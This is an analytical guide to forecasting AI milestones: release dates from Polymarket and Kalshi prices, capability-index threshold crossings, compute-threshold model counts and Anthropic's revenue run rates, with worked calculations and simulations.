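Fees have a small effect on most release contracts. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows $177 in fees on $60,000 of trading in one contract on Anthropic's Claude 5, or 0.3%. In Whelan's model in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants*, a fee on winnings can move the price away from the true probability, but a trading fee that takes the same amount from both sides does not. Equal fees still hurt buyers of unlikely outcomes more, since a 1-cent fee costs a fifth of the stake on a 5-cent "yes" and about a hundredth on a 95-cent "no".

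Buyers also tie up their money until the contract settles. If cash earns 4% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, a "no" contract that is certain to pay $1 in nine months is worth about 97 cents today. The "yes" price can therefore stay near 3 cents for an event that everyone considers impossible. Over one week the effect is less than 0.1 cents. PredictMarketCap attributes a 97-cent price on a contract with a week left partly to tied-up capital, but most of the 3-cent gap must have another cause, such as a real chance of the other outcome.

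The best-documented distortion is the favourite–longshot bias, bettors' tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found it in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Those priced under 10 cents won far less often than buyers needed to break even. Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, examined 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, which implies a true chance of about 0.6%.

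On Polymarket the size of the bias depends on how one averages. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated what 561 million purchases would have returned if the buyers had held them until the contracts settled:

| Weighting | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
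| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | Positive |

The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. In the last row, related contracts count as one event. This matters for AI releases because the cheap early contracts in a deadline ladder all lose if the model is late. Results for the Tech category, which had about 1% of the money, also changed with the weighting. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore give no firm correction for AI contracts.

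A forecaster who wants to correct a price p anyway can stretch its log-odds by a factor b to get a probability q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Becker's result for 5-cent contracts corresponds to b = 1.06, which lowers a price of 21.5% to 20% and one of 3.6% to 3.0%. The right value of b varies, because *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Kalshi and Polymarket prices depends on the subject, the time left and trade size, and that prices on political events are often too close to 50%. Even a bias that costs a gambler a fifth of their stake usually changes a forecast by a percentage point or less, while misreading a market's rules can change it much more.

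### The Claude 5 contracts

On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed Claude 5 at 3.6% for release by 31 March and 21.5% for release by 30 April. Neither contract paid out. Anthropic did release a new flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, in April. *Anthropic's Claude Design Launch and its Impact on Trading* (Miller, 2026) reports that the model was already powering the company's design product on 17 April. The rules for a later deadline, as reproduced by Struct, required a model to be named Claude 5 or be recognised as the successor to Claude 4, and "Claude 4.5 or similar" did not count. The 21.5% price therefore applied to a narrower event than the release of any new Anthropic flagship by the end of April.

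A copy of Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by* market from 13 May shows a 6% chance of release by 31 May, 18% by 30 June and 81% by 30 September. These prices imply a 12% chance of release in June and 63% in the third quarter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 27 days after the copy was made. The September contract had $17,762 in trades, compared with $415,535 for the May contract.

The contract depended on the successor clause because the model was named "Claude Fable 5", not "Claude 5". In Struct's record of trades after the launch, "yes" rose quickly from 88 cents to 99.9 cents, so some traders hesitated briefly before agreeing that Fable counted.

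Polymarket had a second set of contracts on the same model, under the name Claude Mythos. It had opened them on 27 March, after a leak about an Anthropic model of that name, according to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*. Shortly after Fable's release, Polymarket added a condition that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, a phrase Anthropic had used in its announcement of Fable 5. Traders who had bet on other dates were furious and argued that Fable was much more limited than the leaked model. Struct later listed the Mythos contract for 9 June at 100%, with $1.21 million in trades.

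The name "Fable" surfaced only in the last days before the launch, according to a trader's comment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Until then, anyone trading a Claude 5 contract had to estimate two things:

price ≈ P(release by the deadline) × P(the rules count it, if released)

The 18% price for 30 June could have reflected an 18% chance of a release that was certain to count under the contract's rules, or a 36% chance of a release that had a 50% chance of counting. A forecaster can't tell which from the price alone, but can look for a contract with a broader rule, or estimate the chance that a release would count from how the platform treated earlier model names.

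Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then restored it. The suspension does not affect a contract on whether the model was released by a given date, but it could decide a contract on whether the model is available on a particular day.

### The false alarm on DeepSeek V4

The same March article reported that Polymarket's contract on a release of DeepSeek V4 by 31 March had risen 36 percentage points in 24 hours. PredictMarketCap called this "prediction markets at their most useful" and suggested that traders had noticed something before the press. DeepSeek missed the deadline and released a preview of V4 on 24 April.

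The size of the jump is doubtful. The article gives the price as 4.9%, and a price can't be 4.9% after rising 36 points. It may have risen and fallen back, or the site may have combined figures from different times. Other records of the March question show how much the price varied:

| Date in March 2026 | Market | Price for V4 in March |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 March | Manifold | 80% |
| 13 March | Polymarket | 33.5% |
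| About 13 March | Manifold | 48% to 64% |
| About 15 March | Manifold | 75% to 78% |
| 24 March | Polymarket | 4.9%, after the reported jump |
| 25 March | Manifold | 10% |

The Manifold prices come from *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026*. Part of the gap between the markets may come from their rules, since Manifold's contract also counted an announcement, while Polymarket's required public access. But one trader noted that two purchases of 200 units of play money had pushed the Manifold price up to 78% without any news. By then, DeepSeek had missed reported launch windows in mid-February, in early March and on 9 March.

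Real-money markets can be thin too. PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 31* listed $16,100 available to trade against on 13 March, although total trading volume had reached $371,800. Total volume includes every past trade, so it is a poor guide to how large an order would move the price now.

A month later, a similar jump in the odds of a GPT-5.5 release proved correct. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reported that the contract on a release by 23 April had risen from 64% to 93% in a week after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* describes a rise from 61% to 86% in one day, just before or on the day of the launch. OpenAI released the model on 23 April. Both articles are brief market notes on one site, so their exact prices are somewhat uncertain.

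The GPT-5.5 jump followed a public leak, and the contract for 30 April rose with it, from 89% to 98.9%. The DeepSeek jump had no identified cause, and Manifold's price was at 10% a day later. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise can take a few minutes to look for a public cause and check whether related contracts and other markets agree. If the cause is a public leak, the forecaster should not also apply a likelihood ratio for it, because the price already includes it.

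The DeepSeek preview then caused another dispute. The rules for a contract on 24 April excluded preview versions unless DeepSeek positioned them as its new flagship. Coinlive reported three rounds of dispute on UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on how Polymarket's contested contracts settle. The last trades Struct lists are at 99.9 cents for "yes", so traders expected the preview to count. The price of such a contract on the day of release is a forecast of the vote.

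### Trading by insiders

Employees who know a launch date can make money by betting on it, and several reports suggest that some have. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets (trading accounts) around OpenAI events, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. The largest cluster concerned the ChatGPT browser. Within 40 hours of the launch, 13 wallets with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on its date, about $24,000 each. That is five times the total traded in the Claude 5 contract for 12 June.

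In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported.

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff in a memo. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) notes that the company did not reveal the person's identity or trades, so the dismissal does not link that employee to any of the 77 positions.

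The browser cluster is the strongest trading evidence because so many new wallets appeared at once with so much money. The December bets are much weaker evidence, since someone who reads the press closely could have made a winning bet of a few thousand dollars. Analysts also find suspicious wallets by looking back at bets that won, so false alarms go unrecorded, as they do with leaks.

Broader studies suggest that a few traders are responsible for most of the accuracy of prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who found that 3.14% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. They also flagged 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, as possibly trading on non-public information. These figures cover all subjects, not just AI.

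A simple calculation illustrates how insiders' trades get into the price. Suppose the chance of a release is 30%, one trader in ten knows the answer, and the others buy or sell at random. A buy order then has a 55% chance of arriving if the release is coming and a 45% chance if it is not. After one purchase, the probability should rise to

0.3 × 0.55 / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45) = 34%

The probability should fall to 26% after a sale. If purchases outnumber sales by five, it reaches 54%. These updates don't require knowing which traders are insiders.

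The same calculation explains why insiders drive others away. A professional dealer who quotes prices to both buyers and sellers must sell at 34 cents and buy at 26 to break even. If three traders in ten are insiders, the dealer has to sell at 44 and buy at 19, so ordinary traders get much worse prices. Semafor argues that large trading firms such as Citadel Securities won't join these markets if they expect to trade against insiders, but concedes that the platforms benefit when insiders push prices toward the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, takes the opposite side, calling insider trading "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers".

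For people who read the price but don't trade, Astral Codex Ten is right that insider trading makes it more accurate in the last days before a launch, when employees know the date. Earlier, employees often have no reliable information to trade on, because the company may still change the date. An insider who bet on Google's plan to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 would have made the price less accurate. If dealers have also left months before a launch, the market has less money in it when ordinary traders' judgement matters most.

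Enforcement may now remove some insider trades. On 27 May 2026, US authorities charged a Google engineer with using confidential data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. The case concerned Google's "Year in Search" rankings of the most searched people, not a model release (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). An earlier criminal case concerned a soldier who allegedly bet on a military operation in Venezuela.

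The legal theory would also apply to contracts on release dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, treats event contracts as swaps, so its anti-fraud rules apply to them. The firm lists contracts on product launches among those that could get employees into trouble. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to forbid trading on confidential information, though its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had earlier praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

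If these measures work, a low price just before a deadline will become weaker evidence that no launch is coming. In 2025, a forecaster could reason that if a launch were coming, someone at the company would already have bought. An employee who fears prosecution won't buy, so the price stays low whether or not a launch is planned. Prices in the final days may therefore be less accurate from now on than their record suggests.

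### Weight at one day, two weeks and three months

The prices that PredictMarketCap recorded on 24 March allow a small check at three distances:

| Days to deadline | Contract | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Claude 5 | 3.6% | No |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 | 4.9% | No |
| 37 | GPT-5.5 | 58% | Yes |
| 37 | Claude 5 | 21.5% | No |
| 98 | GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | Yes |
| 98 | GPT-6 | 21% | No |

All six contracts were priced on the right side of 50%. But six contracts on four models are a small sample, and the two with a week left were easy to predict. Two other prices, the 18% for Claude 5 by 30 June and Manifold's 78% for DeepSeek V4, were on the wrong side.

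An analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts in Asterisk (2026) found that higher trading volume went with better accuracy for contracts lasting 90 days or more, but found no statistically significant relationship for shorter ones. The article also judged AI markets too poor in quality to inform decisions, though its example was weekly contracts on which model is best, not contracts on release dates. Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with the markets.

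To combine a price with an estimate of their own, forecasters can average the two in log-odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = w × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − w) × ln(r / (1 − r))

Here p is the price, r is the forecaster's own estimate from base rates and signs, and w is the weight on the price. Because the two weights add up to 1, a leak that has moved both numbers doesn't count double. The weights below are a judgement from the evidence above, not a measurement, and the last column uses a price of 80% and an own estimate of 40%:

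| Time to the deadline | Weight on the price | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9 | 77% |
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 62% |
| Three months | 0.33 | 55% |

One day before a contract closes, the market price should get nine-tenths of the weight, because traders may know things that base rates can't reveal. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices became more accurate as contracts approached closing. The remaining tenth allows for the chance that traders misread the contract's rules, the price is out of date, or an insider didn't trade. The price should get less weight if the name of the coming model is uncertain.

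At a two-week horizon, the price mostly reflects leaks and press reports that the forecaster can also read, and a few trades can change it a lot. A sudden rise with no public cause deserves less than half the usual weight until it also appears in a second market or in the price for a nearby deadline.

Three months before a deadline, the company may not have chosen a release date, and there is often little money in the markets for later deadlines. The price of an unlikely outcome can also be a percentage point or so too high, because betting against it ties up traders' money. The spacing of the company's past releases is therefore a better starting point than the market price. The price should still get a third of the weight, because traders may know of plans or delays that a list of past dates doesn't include. On 24 March, for example, they gave GPT-5.5 an 89% chance and GPT-6 a 21% chance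 of release by the same June deadline, a difference that couldn't have been worked out from OpenAI's average gap between releases.

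## When the event is a capability threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. A forecaster who predicted both dates exactly could still have been wrong about the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that a new flagship would set a record. In the scores Epoch AI published in September, Sol had 161.1 and Opus 5 had 161.6, both just below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June.

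A question such as "Will any model score above 165 by 30 September?" depends on whether models improve fast enough, a company releases one that is good enough, someone tests it, and the tester publishes the score. A forecast based only on how fast models improve will usually put the date too early.

### What a trend line leaves out

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the reasoning models that set a record on release. The line rises by 14 points a year, from 137.3 in September 2024 to 162.0 in June 2026. Extending it gives a date for any threshold. The table compares those dates with the release date of the first model to reach each score:

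| Score | Line reaches it | First model to reach it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 20 Nov 2024 | o1, 17 Dec 2024 | 27 days later |
| 145 | 29 Mar 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 18 days later |
| 150 | 5 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 2 days later |
| 155 | 12 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 1 day earlier |
| 160 | 20 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 Apr 2026 | 3 days later |
| 165 | 26 Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 8 days later |

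Only the last row tests a prediction, because Epoch AI fitted the line to the models in the other five rows. The row for 150 is also less impressive than it looks, since Epoch AI defines GPT-5's score as 150.

The line rises every day, but the best available score rises only when a company releases a record-setting model. On an average day between September 2024 and June 2026, the leading model was 32 days old. The line rises 1.2 points in that time, so on an average day it overstates the best available score by about that much. The average delay in the table is only about 10 days because some record-setting models score above the line and cross a threshold early.

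The choice of curve matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. On the index and two other measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the paper could not determine a growth rate.

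They also repeated the analysis with the best score on each day instead of one point per record. One version interpolates between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Simulations have the same problem, because a forecaster who doubles the number of records per year but keeps the size of each gain also doubles the rate of progress, perhaps without meaning to.

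### Simulating the crossing

A simulation treats the wait and the gain separately. For the question of when a model would pass 165, starting from Fable 5's release, it works like this:

1. Start with the current record, 162.48, and its date, 9 June.
2. Draw the wait until the next record from the gamma distribution used earlier for the spacing of records, with shape 4.69 and scale 11.08. Its mean is 52 days.
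3. Draw the gain by picking one of the past gains at random, and add it to the score.
4. If the score is still below 165, go back to step 2.
5. Once it passes 165, add the time between release and publication, if the question's rule depends on publication.
6. Repeat this thousands of times and count the runs that finish by the deadline.

The 12 gains between successive records, from o1-mini to Fable 5, were 6.03, 1.96, 2.43, 0.45, 2.49, 0.29, 2.77, 2.01, 1.15, 2.33, 3.16 and 0.77 points. The spreadsheet formula GAMMA.INV(RAND(), 4.69, 11.08) draws a random waiting time from a gamma distribution.

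One run might draw a wait of 47 days and a gain of 1.15, which gives a record of 163.63 on 26 July. It then draws 39 days and 2.33 points, which gives 165.96 on 3 September, so this run passes 165 in time for a deadline of 30 September but not for one of 31 August. With many runs, and no allowance for publication delay, the shares settle at:

| By the end of | July | August | September | October | November | December |
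|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new record | 56% | 89% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| A score of 165 | 16% | 40% | 64% | 82% | 91% | 96% |

The two rows differ because the next record crosses the threshold in only 25% of runs. Crossing takes two records in 58% of runs and three or more in the rest. The median crossing date is 12 September, with an 80% range from about 20 July to 24 November. A simple extrapolation from Fable 5's score at 15 points a year gives 9 August, with no range.

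Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Astra scored 166. By these scores, Astra crossed the threshold on 3 September, two days after Fable 5.1 came out and 86 days after the starting point. The simulation gave a 42% chance of a crossing by then. That is a good result, but one outcome near the middle of a wide range is weak evidence for the method.

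### Two ways to draw the score

The simulation assumes that the size of a gain doesn't depend on the length of the wait. The alternative is to draw the score from the trend line on the release date, plus some scatter, so that a record after a long wait tends to bring a bigger gain.

For 8 August, the gamma model above gave a 77% chance of a new record within 30 days. Assuming independent gains, the chance of passing 165 in that time was 22%. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record was 161.5 to 170.2 on 20 August, around a trend value of 164.8, so roughly half of the possible scores were above 165. Multiplying 77% by a half gives a chance of just under 40% of passing 165.

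The second method came closer this time, since Astra passed the threshold within the 30 days. Past records don't clearly show whether longer waits bring larger gains. The correlation between the two is 0.28, but it drops to −0.25 without o1, which took 96 days and gained 6 points. There is still reason to expect some relationship, because companies keep improving their unreleased models while the public waits. A forecaster with no strong view could average the two methods' estimates, which gives a chance of about 30%.

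### Scores that change after the fact

A forecaster working in June would not have had the figure of 162.48. When Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI's scores for the same two models were 162.5 and 161.7. Starting the simulation from 161 lowers the chance of passing 165 by 3 September from 42% to 22%. Back-tests with revised data look more accurate than the forecasts people could have made at the time, as they did with insurance claims in the COVID-19 study.

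In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave another revised score for Astra of 169, three points above Lee's figure. Epoch AI had just changed the statistical method behind the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new method as a better way to estimate uncertainty and compare models. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new test results probably explain some of the difference. If Fable 5's score also rose by three points, the date of the 165 crossing would move back to 9 June, the day the forecast began.

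A one-point difference can change the answer. If an edition of the index scored Fable 5.1 at 165, the crossing would move to 1 September. Rounding also matters because Epoch AI often reports whole numbers. A rule that accepts 164.5 as "165" would raise the chance that the next record is enough from 25% to 50%.

A question should therefore specify the edition of the index, or at least whether the first published score counts. If it doesn't, the forecaster can simulate revisions with another random draw, typically one to three points in size.

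When a threshold is crossed also depends on which part of the index is used. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, so it had already passed 165 there before OpenAI released Astra.

### Waiting for the test result

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues published its score of 174 two days later. For the question of whether any model would reach 175 by 31 December, a forecaster at that point needed a new record within 52 days, with time left to test it. The publication delay then has a large effect:

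| Delay from release to published score | 2 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 175 by 31 December, from 174 | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| The same, from 173 | 32% | 18% | 4% |

The table includes the second row because Epoch AI's catalogue has also listed 173 as the top score. Lengthening the delay from two days to two weeks lowers the probability more than lowering the top score by one point.

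OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. Forecasters no longer had to predict when one strong candidate would be released, only what it would score and when Epoch AI would publish the score.

Some testers take much longer to publish results. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. A question about METR's chart with a deadline of 30 April would have resolved "no", although METR had already run its tests.

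Companies usually publish their own test scores on launch day, which removes the delay. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several from Anthropic, including 69.9% for Fable 5.2 on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, and advises readers to treat such figures as claims. A question whose rules accept company figures will resolve sooner, but the company gets to choose how to run the test.

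### Tests that run out or change

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with the Standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the adapter let the model keep its reasoning between moves, while the Standard set-up discarded it after every move so that different companies' models could be compared fairly.

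Whether the model has crossed any threshold between 63% and 99% therefore depends on which official score is used. OpenAI promoted the higher score, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers have no access to the adapter. On launch day, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gave a third figure, 98.6%. Nearly eight weeks later, on 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported both official scores.

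If the rule doesn't name a set-up, the probability has two parts:

P(yes) = P(Standard score passes) + P(only the adapter score passes) × P(the rule accepts the adapter)

Suppose a forecaster in August had estimated a 10% chance that a new model would reach 80% on the Standard set-up, a 30% chance that it would reach 80% only with the adapter, and a 50% chance that the organisers would read the rule as allowing the adapter. The probability of meeting the threshold would be 10% + 30% × 0.5, or 25%.

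Other tests have changed their questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 30 of the 50 would have scored 60%. If all 30 stayed in the new set, it would score about 70% without having improved.

OpenAI says Astra scores 98% on the corrected tier. No later model can beat that by more than two points, so the tier can no longer measure progress among the best models. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* an Epoch AI initiative to audit benchmarks, which could lead to more corrections.

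An index that combines many tests can outlast any one of them, but its scores become less certain at the top of the scale. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 in April 2025 was 3.2 points wide. For Fable 5 it was 6.4 points, more than twice the 2.5 points between its score and the threshold of 165. The interval widened partly because Epoch AI fixes the scale at two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and uncertainty grows with distance from them. It probably also widened because fewer tests still challenge the best models.

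Questions that resolve on the central score don't account for this uncertainty. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, far less than the width of either model's interval. Using Epoch AI's new method, Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

Another index can rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) showed Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index on 9 September, while Lee reported Astra two points ahead on Epoch AI's index. A contract on "the best model" needs a rule for ties as well as a named index.

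### An expert forecast of a threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, which is a stricter version of METR's usual measure. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR's chart showed 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, with almost eight months to go.

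If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass 3.4 hours before the end of May and reach about 12 hours by the end of December. The median could be right only if progress stopped almost completely. A forecaster who started from the latest value and applied even a slow growth rate would have done better.

The panel's median could still match METR's published results even if models surpass it. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Mythos Preview at the 50% level was already "at least 16 hours". Stronger models may also exceed what the tasks can measure at the 80% level, or METR may not publish further results until it has harder tasks. The forecaster has to estimate the chance that METR publishes a higher number, which is lower than the chance that a more capable model exists.

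### Counting models above a compute threshold

Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, not on its scores. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed such thresholds each year.

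The calculation starts with the amount of computation in the largest training run, which is the money invested in hardware, times the computing speed each dollar buys, times the length of the run. In the median scenario, investment grows about 3 times a year, speed per dollar 1.3 times and duration 1.13 times. Together, these increase computation about 4.4 times a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6.

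The researchers then spread the year's other models below that maximum, following the distribution of past training runs. They adjust this distribution to match the number of models expected to use more than 10% of the largest run's computing power. Finally, they draw as many models from it as they expect in the year and count those above the threshold.

They ran this for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
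|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest hardware cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The first notable model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The median projection was 10 such models by 2026. That date has passed, but the projection is hard to check because Epoch AI often adds models late and lists training compute only when there is enough information to estimate it. Of 70 notable new models in 2023, only 44 had an estimate. Frontier companies have since disclosed less, so a count made in January 2026 would have been too low even if the projection was right.

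The projection counts training runs, so a list of releases is no substitute. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model, since DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Public information was not enough to match most of the 84 releases in Keenable's 2025 tally to separate training runs.

Epoch AI's back-test gives a better idea of the error to expect. Epoch used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and was off by 5 on average across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. An error of 5 is about 2% of a projection of 235 but half of a projection of 10.

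The next projection is for about 30 models at the start of 2027. The report's 80% intervals don't give a full predictive distribution for this number, because they cover only uncertainty in inputs that are the same in every scenario, such as hardware efficiency. Uncertainty about investment and the number of models appears only in the differences between scenarios. A rough fix is to treat the conservative figure of 10 and the aggressive figure of 80 as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. With a median of 30, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(80/10) / (2 × 1.28), or 0.81, and the chance of at least 50 models is 26%.

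The probability also depends on who counts the models. Under guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a modified model counts as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, so a regulator could count two models where Epoch AI counts one.

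## Deployment milestones that companies disclose in steps

A company's revenue, its number of users and the power of its data centres change every day, but outsiders get a figure only when the company publishes one. If it reports a value of 14 in February and 30 in April, it passed 20 on an unknown date between the two reports, which statisticians call an interval-censored date.

Companies also choose when to publish deployment figures. They tend to publish after passing a round number or while raising money, and to hold figures back when growth is slow. A forecaster who extrapolates from the last two published figures will therefore often overestimate later growth. Ship counts for the Strait of Hormuz also reached forecasters late, but they came out on a fixed day, whether traffic was high or low.

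### When Anthropic passed $20 billion

Anthropic publishes its run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is the revenue of some recent period scaled up to a full year. The figure was $14 billion when the company announced a funding round on 12 February 2026 and over $30 billion on 6 April, 53 days later. Revenue that grows by a percentage each day follows a straight line on a log scale, so the estimated wait from the first date to the crossing of $20 billion is

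53 × ln(20/14) / ln(30/14) = 53 × 0.357 / 0.762 = 24.8 days

which gives 9 March. Interpolating in dollars would give 4 March, which is too early if growth compounds.

The range depends on how much growth varies. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives a run rate of $9 billion for the end of 2025. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives $47 billion for the May funding round, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives more than $65 billion for July. Taking 28 May and 31 July as the dates of the last two figures:

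| Period | Run rate, $ billion | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 12 February | 9 to 14 | 1.0% |
| 12 February to 6 April | 14 to 30 | 1.4% |
| 6 April to 28 May | 30 to 47 | 0.9% |
| 28 May to 31 July | 47 to 65 | 0.5% |

A simple model treats the logarithm of revenue as a random walk that has to pass through both published figures. Its standard deviation t days into a gap of T days is

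s × √(t × (T − t) / T)

where s measures how much growth varies. The four periods in the table give s = 0.029. On day 24.8 of 53 the standard deviation is 0.107, and dividing by the daily growth of 0.0144 turns this into 7.4 days. The 80% range for the crossing runs from 27 February to 18 March.

The wording of the figures adds a little more uncertainty, because "over $30 billion" could mean $32 billion, which would move the central estimate to 7 March.

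### What the share-offering filing added

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank. The filing gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same total. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.56 billion in the second, matching the figures Morningstar had before the filing. Second-quarter revenue was 6% above the $10.9 billion that Anthropic had reportedly projected.

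These quarterly totals provide a check on the run rates, because a quarter's revenue is its average run rate times the number of days in the quarter, divided by 365. The interpolated run rates imply revenue of $3.9 billion for the first quarter and $10.5 billion for the second, which are 17% and 9% below the totals, respectively.

Moving the whole curve two weeks earlier gives $4.7 billion and $11.5 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. A run rate calculated from the last four weeks of revenue would produce a two-week lag, because it reflects, on average, the business two weeks earlier. Anthropic may use another definition, and Morningstar's analyst said that outsiders don't know how the company tracks the number. If the lag is real, revenue was already coming in at $20 billion a year around 23 February, and the published run rate passed that level around 9 March.

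According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts revenue gross where some rivals count it net, which makes its figures look larger. This difference could affect the answer to a question about which company first passed a revenue threshold, but it would not affect a question about Anthropic alone.

Extrapolation was less accurate than interpolation. A forecaster who extended June and July's growth, with the two-week correction, would have expected third-quarter revenue of $19.1 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives $16.8 billion, or an average of $67 billion a year, barely above the July run rate.

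### ChatGPT's billion weekly users

OpenAI originally aimed to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, as Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports. It got there about seven months late. The public record contains several different billions:

| Date | Figure |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 800 million weekly users |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million weekly users |
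| May 2026 | 1 billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app |
| 29 July 2026 | Weekly users still short of 1 billion |
| 31 July 2026 | Over 1 billion active users of all OpenAI products |
| Early August 2026 | 1 billion weekly users of ChatGPT |
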